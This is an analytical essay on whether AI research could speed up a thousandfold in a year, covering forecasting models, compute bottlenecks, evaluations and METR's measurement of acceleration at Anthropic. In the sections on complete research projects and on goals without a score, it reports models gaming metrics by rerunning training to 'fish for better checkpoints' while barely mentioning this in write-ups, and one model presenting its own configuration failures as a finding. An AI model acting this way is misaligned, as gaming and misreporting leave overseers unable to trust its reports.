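The speed-up rises smoothly between milestones. For example, if it rises from 25x to 250x over the course of 19 years' worth of work, that work takes (19 / ln 10) × (1/25 − 1/250), or about 0.3 years.

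The 19 years come from a short calculation about diminishing returns. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that building an AI as good as a company's median researcher takes 10 years of research in total, and that matching the best researcher takes 5 more, which multiplies cumulative research by 1.5. The next gap is defined as twice as large, so cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 1.5 twice, from 15 years to about 34. If matching the best researcher took 10 more years instead of 5, the next step would take 60 years rather than 19.

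Kokotajlo and Lifland base their 25x speed-up on the two calculations they consider most reliable. One starts with a 7x gain from making every researcher 30 times as fast, after accounting for each having less compute per unit of thinking time. They multiply this by 3 for having more researchers and by 2.5 for making all of them as good as the best, then reduce the product to 26x because AI copies would share blind spots. The other calculation starts from the same five-person survey that Davidson and Houlden used, and gives 24x. They also tried adding up individual improvements, but rejected the result, 417x, as too high.

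The later speed-ups have even less evidence behind them. Eight current or former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind estimated how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one. Their median answer was 6.25x, about half of it (3.25x) from choosing better experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that a superintelligent researcher would be above the best human by twice the gap between the best and the median, so they squared 3.25 to get about 10x and raised the speed-up from 25x to 250x. They then extrapolated once more, to 2,000x.

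The human-only times add up to 118 years. Davidson and Houlden tried to convert them into years of ordinary progress, during which both chips and research staff increase. They put the step from superhuman coder to superintelligent researcher at about six such years and guessed that the final step might take another four. On those estimates, the median AI 2027 forecast fits ten years of ordinary progress into 13 months, so its fastest single year would bring more than a billionfold gain in effective compute. Davidson and Houlden's own simulation gives roughly a 20% chance of something faster.

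Much of the gap between the two forecasts comes from their different values of r. Kokotajlo and Lifland's assumptions imply a value of about 4, compared with Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2. Kokotajlo and Lifland think measurements of efficiency leave out the value of new capabilities, because older methods might never match newer systems with any amount of compute. Davidson doubles r to allow for this, but they think the adjustment is too small.

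Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% range for the total time runs from about three months to more than 70 years, even though they treated the speed-ups as fixed numbers. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead judged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that events were moving about 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's estimates that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. The November estimate supports the forecast of early acceleration, but it provides little evidence about the much larger speed-ups assumed after full automation.

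### The revised model

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the separate guesses for each milestone with one continuous simulation. In the simulation, AI first automates coding, then learns to choose and interpret experiments as well as the best human researchers, and finally improves itself without human help. Unlike the two earlier models, the model includes growth in compute.

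The new model gives the most weight to "research taste", the ability to choose useful experiments and learn from them. Faster coding helps less and less once a company is short of chips for experiments, but better taste lets the company learn more from each experiment. Progress can keep accelerating through taste alone if taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find.

With median inputs, each doubling of the research speed-up takes 20% longer than the one before, whereas in the AI 2027 model each took about 30% less time. The difference comes mostly from a lower estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves. AI Futures Project based that estimate on how fast AI had moved through the range of human ability on other tasks. Doubling times still shortened in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they shortened at least as quickly as in AI 2027.

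Using Lifland's inputs, the model gives a 26% chance that AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence within a year and a 43% chance within three. After considering factors outside the model, such as the automation of chip production, Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%.

If the gap equals about ten years of ordinary progress, as Davidson and Houlden's conversion suggests, it spans ten orders of magnitude. Crossing it in three years would require growth of more than 1,000-fold in at least one of those years. The chance of such a year would therefore be at least 43% in the model and 60% in Lifland's overall view. This is close to Davidson and Houlden's result, but it includes gains from additional chips as well as software, and the conversion is very rough.

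In their August 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues made their model simulate the training of each new AI, because a company has to train a new AI before it can benefit from most software improvements. This lowered the model's estimated chance of very fast progress. Davidson and Houlden had found that retraining had little effect, but they let training runs become shorter as progress accelerated.

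### A simpler model without a thousandfold year

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, many of them intuitive guesses. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has eight, and describes software progress with one equation:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

L is human labour, f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated, and C is compute. The exponents α and ζ measure how much labour and compute contribute, and β again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. As in Tadepalli's model, people concentrate on the tasks that AI cannot yet do, so at 99% automation each of those tasks gets 100 times as much human labour as it would without AI.

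In most simulations, software efficiency rises between 1,000-fold and ten-million-fold by 2035. Even ten-million-fold growth over nine years averages about 6x a year, slightly above the model's assumed rate of 5x a year for January 2026. Multiplied by the initial compute growth of 2.6x a year, that would increase effective compute about 16x a year, far short of 1,000x.

METR deliberately chose conservative assumptions, so its model isn't strong evidence against the others. In the model, AI never automates the last research tasks and never gains research taste beyond the human range. The model is meant to forecast when automation arrives, not how fast progress becomes afterwards.

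Automation can achieve little when research depends heavily on compute. Under METR's assumptions, α, the exponent on labour, is between about 0.1 and 0.35. If it is 0.2, a hundredfold increase in labour per task makes software research only 100^0.2, or about 2.5, times as fast. At 0.35, research is still only about five times as fast.

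## What could hold progress below 1,000x

Unlike METR's simpler model, forecasts of thousandfold growth in a year assume that a company with many more researchers but the same chips would progress much faster. The shortage of chips for experiments is therefore the first bottleneck to examine.

### Chips for experiments

Researchers can't tell in advance which ideas will improve a model. *When Decades Become Days*, Second Thoughts' analysis of the AI 2027 scenario, points out that researchers have plenty of ideas and find the good ones by training models to test them. If a company's AI workforce grew a thousandfold on the same chips, each researcher would have a thousandth as much compute for experiments, and at some point extra researchers could do little except wait for their turn to run one.

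How soon that happens depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, here between labour and compute rather than between research tasks. If σ is 0, labour and compute are useful only in fixed proportions, like taxi drivers and taxis. If σ is between 0 and 1, extra labour helps, but only up to a limit set by the amount of compute. If σ is 1 or above, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute.

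The standard formula, if labour and compute matter equally at the start, is:

F = (½ × C^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

F is research output, C is compute and L is labour, each relative to its starting level. If σ is below 1 and compute stays fixed, output approaches 2^(σ/(1−σ)) times its starting level as labour grows without limit.

| σ | Research output with 100x the labour | With unlimited labour |
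|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1x | 1x |
| 0.5 | 2.0x | 2x |
| 0.8 | 5.3x | 16x |
| 0.9 | 7.5x | 512x |
| 1.0 | 10x | no limit |
| 2.0 | 30x | no limit |

The earlier calculation with r at 1 required research 6.3 times as fast as normal. By this formula, no amount of labour could achieve that if σ is below about 0.73. If σ is 0.8, the company would need about 210 times as much labour. Davidson and Houlden's simulation has no such limit because its even split between labour and compute implicitly sets σ to 1.

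Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024. If the companies responded by using far more compute per employee, they presumably found it easy to replace one with the other. The estimating equation is:

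ln(research compute / staff) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

Data from 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, give a σ of 2.58, meaning that companies used about 2.6% more compute per employee for every 1% fall in its relative price. If σ is that high, compute would not be a bottleneck.

As the leading models get bigger, realistic tests of new ideas do too, so progress may depend on how many experiments a company can run at nearly the scale of its best model. In their second version, Whitfill and Wu used this number as an input, measuring it as research compute divided by training compute, and estimated σ at −0.10. Negative values are impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more chips.

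Neither estimate is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute, so, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024, they assumed it was always a third of training compute. In the second estimate, this assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company in every year. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so the nearly perfect fit is partly automatic. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the second estimate "could be badly wrong".

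The first estimate is also fragile, falling to 1.49 if they use only data from 2020 onwards and to 0.89 if they calculate the price of compute differently. In their theory, any value below 1 prevents an explosion unless new ideas get easier to find as software improves, which they consider implausible. But at 0.89, the formula above still lets research become more than 300 times as fast before it reaches its limit. A σ slightly below 1 would therefore not prevent the temporary burst of speed that a thousandfold year needs.

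In reply to the compute objection, Davidson argues that researchers can learn from smaller experiments and that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. Davidson also argues that algorithms have kept improving even though the largest training runs have grown so fast that companies cannot run many more near-frontier experiments than they could years ago.

Whitfill and Wu note that better algorithms don't increase the number of experiments a company can run at the scale of its best model, because they improve that model as much as they improve the experiments. The reply that experiments will need less compute therefore depends on whether results from small experiments hold for large models, and scale-dependent algorithms are one reason to doubt that they do. A researcher who can extrapolate reliably from runs a thousandth of the size gets a thousand times as many useful experiments.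 If AI systems kept getting better at such extrapolation, they would keep loosening the limit.

Second Thoughts breaks down AI 2027's most extreme speed-up, about 2,500x, into improvements that better research could bring: experiments would be 10 times better chosen, 5 times more informative and 25 times smaller, and avoiding bugs that would have wasted half of them would add another factor of two. Achieving all of that would be extraordinary, but a 6x speed-up would require only avoiding those bugs and making experiments a third of the size.

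Companies will also have more chips by the end of the year. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity that the world adds each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. If compute for experiments grew that fast, the limit on research speed would rise by the same factor. At a σ of 0.5, the limit would rise from 2x to 5x over the year, which is still too slow for 1,000x.

### How many training runs fit in a year

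An improvement to training methods doesn't make the AI researchers better until the company has trained a new model with it. If the main training run takes three months, four runs fit in a year, and to reach 1,000x, each would have to produce a model with 5.6 times the effective compute of the one before.

Models also lag behind the newest methods, because each training run mostly uses the methods available when it starts. If software improves 1,000-fold over the year at a steady exponential rate, the last run to finish within the year starts at the end of September, when methods are only 178 times as efficient as on 1 January. Shorter runs can use newer methods, but they use less compute on the same chips.

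| Length of final run | Efficiency of methods at its start | Compute relative to a three-month run | Gain in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 178x | 1 | 178x |
| 1.7 months | 376x | 0.57 | 213x |
| 1 month | 562x | 0.33 | 187x |
| 1 week | 876x | 0.08 | 67x |

The best length for the final training run is about seven weeks, and even then the finished model has only about a fifth of the thousandfold gain. To have a model with the full gain by 31 December, the company would need a final run of about six weeks and a software improvement of about 5,900x. That is 12.5 doublings instead of ten, so software would have to improve about a quarter faster than the simple calculation suggests.

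The 5.5-fold reallocation of chips from other work, described earlier, would shorten a three-month training run to about 17 days, but it would also halve the compute for experiments. No number of chips can make a run arbitrarily short, because each training step needs the result of the previous one.

Companies can avoid much of the delay by updating models they already have. Reinforcement learning can continue from an existing model, and better tools or faster ways of running the model need no retraining. New architectures and new pretraining data usually require training from scratch. The calculation here therefore suggests a moderate delay, but one large enough to bring a forecast that only just reaches 1,000x below that level.

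### Data and feedback from the world

With old methods, a thousandfold gain from compute would require about 32 times as much text. If the gain comes from software, new methods must get the same result from existing text or make up the shortfall with synthetic data. Human learning suggests that this is possible, but nobody has shown that automated researchers could achieve most of it in a year.

The kind of data may matter more than the amount. Patel argues that machine-learning researchers can improve data without outside experts. This is a good argument for pretraining, but a weaker one for skills that people learn on the job, because much of what matters there was never written down.

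Second Thoughts uses Waymo, Google's self-driving car project, to illustrate how real-world experience reveals problems that developers miss. Waymo has spent years testing cars on real roads. When it rented a car park beside two apartment buildings in San Francisco, its idle cars gathered there at night and honked at one another, which apparently none of the developers had foreseen. In AI 2027, by contrast, AI systems become superhuman at business strategy without much chance to run a business, and at biology with little help from biologists.

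This is a strong objection to the idea that AI would become a thousand times better at everything within a year. If each round of improvement in a skill requires a three-month trial with customers, a company gets only four rounds in a year, however fast its researchers think. The objection is weaker for effective compute, because an AI that designs training methods gets most of its feedback from training runs in the company's own data centres. A company could reach 1,000x in effective compute while its models remained poor at jobs they had never tried.

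### Choosing experiments

Better judgement about which experiments to run has the same effect as more chips. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures that judgement separately from coding ability. The model under test describes experiments and interprets the results, while the same coding agent carries them out in every attempt. The eight unpublished tasks range from selecting pretraining data to protecting a model against malicious prompts. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one H100, a widely used AI chip, and at most 120 hours of real time.

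Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task, using the same coding agent, and models were compared with the best human attempt. A model that needs 20 hours of computing to match a result that took the expert 40 has a "compute multiplier" of 2x.

Claude Opus 5.5 reached a multiplier of 2.3x, with a 95% interval from 1.15x to 4.4x. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for human attempts. The multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3 months since. Another year at that rate would increase it 16-fold, which would relieve much of the shortage of compute for experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn used the new rate in the AI Futures Model, the probability that better research taste alone could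 sustain an explosion rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that taste improves as fast in large-scale research as on a single chip.

The models' final scores show no such acceleration. Relative to the expert's score, they have doubled every 14.6 months since 2023. Models are improving much faster at reaching a good result with less compute than at reaching better results. This is similar to the difference between catching up with the frontier and advancing it. Some of the gap may reflect diminishing returns, because the last improvements to a score are usually the hardest.

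Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas. They used an AI to classify 540 of the models' submissions, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. Neither did about 1,600 other experiments from the best attempts. But none of the human submissions contained one either, so the result may only show that people and models rarely invent anything in 40 hours on one chip.

People still handled noisy results better than Claude Fable 5.1 did. In the attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. The model rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was real.

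### Complete research projects

Models do much worse when they have to complete a whole project. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of computing each and asked them to invent a training technique. It had to match the improvement that human researchers had achieved with SDPO, a method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

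Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after adjusting for how much its method slowed training. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. In a transcript, Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but it barely mentioned them in its write-up. Newer models that had probably learned about SDPO during training also fell short, so coming up with the idea was only part of the difficulty.

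Epoch AI also tests models on its own staff's work, such as planning research and designing graphics, and grades the results by hand against the standard it applies to employees. A score of 100% means it would be happy to hand over the task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In one pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

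*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported the next round in November. None of the six models met the standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index are similar. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble identifying the most important findings.

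TasteVal's results and those of Epoch AI's tests can both be right, though they seem to conflict on how close AI is to replacing researchers. In TasteVal, someone else has already chosen the problem, written the scoring program and taken over the coding, so a model can be excellent at what remains and still be unable to run a project alone. Full automation depends on the tasks that AI does worst, so Epoch AI's tests are better evidence of when it might arrive, while TasteVal is better evidence of how fast research could go afterwards.

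Current failures are also weak evidence of how models will perform next year. If the two rounds are comparable, the best average score rose by 17 points within weeks. Hong and colleagues had already dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try.

### Goals without a score

Cindy Wu (not the Cheryl Wu who worked with Whitfill) objected to Patel's forecast of rapid self-improvement, arguing that AI can only improve on a metric that somebody has defined. Wu thinks most of the work of building general AI is turning vague aims into precise goals that a model can pursue without gaming them. An AI that optimizes a flawed measure will exploit the flaws, and repairing the damage later is expensive.

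Patel answers that AI research already has good measures, such as loss on unseen text. Others could be how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen, or how many open mathematical problems it solves. Patel adds that improvements found with a narrow measure often turn out to be general. Researchers designed the Transformer to improve translation and later used it to generate text and images. Developers first tuned reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and the same methods now help in many fields.

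Mathematics is the main precedent in Patel's *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). AI systems have solved a Millennium Prize problem, although the philosopher Toby Ord sees very little evidence that they can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel argues that this weakness would matter less in AI research. Mathematicians value a proof partly for the understanding it brings, whereas AI companies mainly want to know whether a new training recipe works.

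Patel has a strong case about effective compute, because researchers measure it partly by pretraining loss. But pretraining loss doesn't capture most of the gains from reinforcement learning. Measuring those gains requires carefully designed tests, and Wu's objection applies to the work of designing them.

The experiments above support both of them. Owen and Bye gave the models a clear metric, and the models gamed it. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn found no cheating in the newest models' official submissions. They credit this partly to careful task design, but they spent an average of about 30 hours building each task. An automated research programme would need a steady supply of such tasks, each harder than the last. If people had to build them, that work would become the bottleneck.

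Jaffe and Sherburn also tested the models without a metric by hiding the scoring rule and the data used to check progress on four tasks. The compute multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.06. Four tasks are too few for a firm conclusion, and the experts whose results set the standard had been able to see their scores. Still, both models kept about half their efficiency, and Opus 5.0 usually worked around the missing metric by building its own test from public data.

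Choosing which problems to work on is harder to measure, and models seem to be worse at it. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced researchers compared pairs of proposals for AI safety experiments. Claude Fable 5 agreed with their choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher and 50% for guessing. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) asked models to write research proposals from the literature available in 2025 and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched people on broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. Both tests reward agreement with human researchers, so they would also penalize a model whose unusual ideas were better.

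### Naam's case for a weak feedback loop

Ramez Naam, a technology forecaster and novelist who predicted the fall in solar prices, doubts that even fully automated research would set off an intelligence explosion. He estimates in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (Naam, 2026) that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If a self-sustaining loop means an r of 1, his estimate implies an r between 0.1 and 0.2. That is far below the published estimates for AI software, and below even the 0.4 at the bottom of Davidson and Houlden's range.

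If Naam is right, software progress alone will not increase AI capabilities 1,000-fold in a year. With an r of 0.2 and the weaker feedback assumed in the earlier table of required speed-ups, research would have to start at about 2,000 times its normal speed to achieve the ten doublings needed.

The growth models behind the thousandfold forecasts already include two of Naam's premises, that ideas get harder to find and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources. The dispute is over whether automated labour would grow fast enough to compensate.

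Naam also argues that companies may need better AI just to maintain the current pace. This is plausible before full automation. If staff numbers kept growing at the recent rate of 2.4x a year, a staff of 1,000 would reach nearly 14,000 in three years. When hiring slows, part of AI's contribution will only make up for the people the companies didn't hire.

Epoch AI's tests have supported the premise that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest. This is mainly a reason to expect full automation to arrive later, and it doesn't show that r is low once it does.

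Naam's claim that there are no signs of acceleration now looks wrong. OpenAI's record of pretraining loss and METR's estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic, both published after the essay, suggest acceleration. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in November, which Epoch AI says is above the earlier trend for reasoning models. A twofold speed-up is far short of a runaway explosion, but it would be harder to explain if r were 0.1 or 0.2, unless most of it came from extra compute or a large one-time gain from automation. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that better data could change the conclusion.

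### Which bottlenecks stop progress and which delay it

An r as low as Naam's would stop acceleration. A σ close to zero would too, because research could then speed up only as new chips arrived. A research task that AI never learned to do would eventually have the same effect, though nobody has identified one.

Training time, slow feedback from the world and the work of building good tests would delay acceleration, and a delay could be enough to keep progress below 1,000x in a single year. If the company spends three months checking that its new AI researchers are reliable, software efficiency must double every 27 days instead of every 36 to reach 1,000x in the remaining nine months.

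Limited data and hard-to-score goals would mostly restrict what the resulting models can do, leaving them strongest at tasks where a computer can check the answer. A σ moderately below 1 would instead limit research speed. At a σ of 0.8, research could go at most 16 times as fast as normal until more chips arrived. That is fast enough to fit three years of total progress into one year, but not the ten years that AI 2027 implies.

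## Acceleration measured inside AI companies

Nobody can yet test how much these bottlenecks would slow fully automated research. But AI systems already do part of the research at the leading companies, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines in detail how much faster one of them had become.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the staff interviewed about fifteen people and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the analysis.

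The central measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

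The measured trend depends on which models are included. In its tests for acceleration, Epoch AI found that more frequent releases can look like faster progress if an analyst carries the best score forward unchanged until the next release. Drawing a straight line between releases avoids this distortion.

When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. It also suggests that other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case combining their scores with Anthropic's is misleading.

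METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence" that METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from helping other developers. The redacted evidence includes the reasons for the 80% guess. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks METR is hinting that the redacted case is stronger than the public one. He may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine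 it.

Anthropic's safety policy also sets a threshold at a factor of two, reached when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and judged it more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), judged it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

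### Converting the ratio

To turn a ratio of AECI trends into growth in effective compute, one has to assume that the score rises in step with the logarithm of effective compute:

AECI = a + b × log₁₀(effective compute)

Here a and b are constants, so each tenfold gain in effective compute adds the same number of points. If scores rise 1.9 times as fast, the company's effective compute is growing by 1.9 times as many orders of magnitude a year. If the ordinary rate is 10x a year, the faster rate is 10^1.9, or about 80x.

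| METR's figure | Pace relative to before | Yearly growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| AECI, all developers included | 1.4 | 25x |
| AECI, Anthropic only | 1.9 | 80x |
| 95% interval for Anthropic | 1.5–2.8 | 32x–630x |
| Range across analysis choices | 1.1–2.9 | 13x–790x |
| Range that would not surprise METR | 1.3–3 | 20x–1,000x |

Growth of 1,000-fold in a single year is therefore at the very top of METR's range, although a higher ordinary rate would raise every figure in the last column.

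The recent AECI trend is about 29 points a year, which puts the earlier one at about 15. The conversion assumes that a tenfold gain in capabilities still adds about 15 points, so 29 points correspond to growth of 80x a year, and a thousandfold year would raise the score by about 46 points. That assumption may well be wrong. If a tenfold gain now adds 20 points, because developers have become better at training models for the sort of task that benchmarks contain, 29 points correspond to growth of 28x a year.

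### One big jump or a steeper trend

Part of the rise came from a single model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026. Anthropic estimated that it was 5.8 points above the earlier trend, equivalent to about five months of progress at the old rate. Claude Opus 4.7, a later release from a smaller family of models, was only one point above the same trend.

In the spring, Benjamin Todd considered several explanations in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The result could have been a fluke, or Anthropic may have been catching up after falling behind on the Epoch index. Anthropic may also have used an unusually large amount of training compute, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests it was about five times as large. Such a large increase in compute brings future progress forward, but the company can't repeat it every few months.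 Todd's remaining explanation was that AI had begun to help with AI development.

METR's data from unreleased models make it less plausible that progress made a single jump without speeding up. Mowshowitz notes that, from public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump and the rate of progress had otherwise stayed the same. But scores kept rising for newer internal models, which raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9.

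The forum user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a one-time jump at Mythos, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as the earlier one, fits the points quite well. By the conversion above, that slope means 43x a year. This matters for a forecast because the 80x figure would then include a gain that happened only once. Too few models have come out since Mythos to tell whether this explanation is right.

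### From a doubled pace to a tenfold labour uplift

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the unredacted version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must be speeding up researchers by much more, perhaps tenfold.

The argument starts with software because AI is not currently adding chips. If software normally supplies half of overall progress, it has to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double, because the other half still contributes 0.5 and software must supply the remaining 1.5. Cotra puts the figure at 2.5 to 3 but uses 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

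Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, so that software progress is proportional to the square root of each. Under this assumption, a two- to threefold speed-up requires four to nine times the labour.

These two steps are very sensitive to the starting number. If software supplies half of ordinary progress and AI causes all of the acceleration, they give:

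| Overall pace of progress | Speed-up of software progress | Labour uplift required |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.6x | 2.6x |
| 1.4x | 1.8x | 3.2x |
| 1.9x | 2.8x | 7.8x |
| 2.0x | 3.0x | 9x |
| 3.0x | 5.0x | 25x |

With METR's all-developer ratio of 1.4, the labour uplift is about 3x, a far less startling number than 9x.

The square root, an exponent of 0.5 on labour, is also an assumption. Greenblatt has suggested 0.55, which lowers the labour uplift needed to triple software progress from 9x to about 7x. METR's simpler forecasting model allows exponents from about 0.1 to 0.35. At 0.2, tripling software progress would take 243 times the labour. Nobody at Anthropic reports an uplift that large, so either labour matters more than METR's model allows or AI has not tripled software progress.

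The same reasoning gives some evidence about how tight the compute bottleneck is. With σ at 0.5 in the standard formula, no amount of extra labour can make research more than twice as fast on a given supply of chips. For AI labour to have tripled software progress, σ has to be above about 0.61. If overall progress is actually only 1.4 times as fast as before, σ only has to be above 0.46. METR's measurement would count against the tightest version of the bottleneck, provided AI caused most of the acceleration. AI could also have helped by choosing better experiments, which would get more progress from each unit of compute.

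Cotra's last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. A company that moves faster uses up its easy ideas faster, so it needs ever more labour to stay at the new pace. Suppose, for example, that a company's staff normally grows 2.4x a year and its compute for experiments 3x. Under the square-root rule, its research input grows by √(2.4 × 3), or about 2.7x a year. If that is just enough to keep software progress steady, keeping progress at twice the old rate requires research input to grow 2.7², or about 7.2x, a year. Compute growth contributes a factor of √3, or about 1.7, so effective labour has to grow about 17x a year. Hiring supplies 2.4x, and AI has to supply the remaining 7.2x.

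On those numbers, a labour uplift of 4x at the start of the faster period would have to reach nearly 8x four months later. Cotra settles on roughly 10x but stresses that the figure could be substantially higher or lower. Cotra compares a 10x uplift to putting every researcher in a time warp, where they get ten days of work done for each day that passes outside. This is different from giving each researcher nine colleagues, because the colleagues would partly duplicate one another's work.

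In what Cotra calls the naive extrapolation, better AI speeds up researchers further, so they build better AI sooner. If this compounds, it leads to superintelligence within a year.

Extrapolating from a doubled pace to further acceleration is the weakest part of the argument, because a one-time boost could also double the pace. Under the example's assumptions, AI's help has to grow sevenfold a year just to keep progress from slowing down again. Reaching a thousandfold year from a 10x baseline requires software progress five times as fast as it used to be, and a labour uplift of at least 25x. METR reported no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which supports the extrapolation, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks.

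### Code, surveys and the size of the uplift

Another way to estimate the labour uplift starts from how much code people write. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer contributed eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, and warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, asked what the figure implies. Kwa's simplest model is:

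U = M^β

U is the labour uplift, M is the factor by which code output rose, and β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. If M is 8 and β is one half, U is about 2.8.

The uplift depends little on how well extra code can replace other research work. If it replaces other work badly, researchers must have moved their time away from coding, so they could have produced eight times the code only if AI made each hour of coding more than 20 times as productive. That would free enough time for other work to bring the uplift to about 2.75. If extra code replaces other work well, researchers spend most of their day coding, the gain per hour is smaller, and the uplift is about 2.9.

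Other assumptions affect Kwa's estimate more. In one of METR's experiments, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines of code for the same task when they could use AI. Adjusting for that, and for AI speeding up unimportant code the most, lowers the estimate to about 2x. People may also be writing code of little value, such as a web page for a project that didn't need one. Kwa's central estimate for coding agents is about 2.5x, which excludes any help with other tasks.

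Running Cotra's reasoning forwards from Kwa's 2.5x labour uplift, with Greenblatt's exponent, implies that software progress is about 1.7 times as fast. If software supplies half of ordinary progress, overall progress is about 1.3 times as fast, which raises a baseline of 10x a year to 21x. For both estimates to be right, the uplift would have had to quadruple between the spring and October. New internal models could explain some of that increase, but it is a large one for five months.

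Cotra also cites informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their own uplift at about 12x. These reports roughly match the 10x figure, but staff estimates may be unreliable. The median answer in a March staff survey was 4x, and in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that the company was getting the equivalent of employees working four times as fast at everything. METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and had found that Anthropic counted one missing response as a "no".

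People are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work. In METR's early study, AI slowed developers down by about 20%, but they believed it had made them about 20% faster. In a later survey of technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median reported increase was 3x for speed but only 1.4x to 2x for the value of their work. An employee who says "12x" may be thinking of speed on the tasks where AI helps most.

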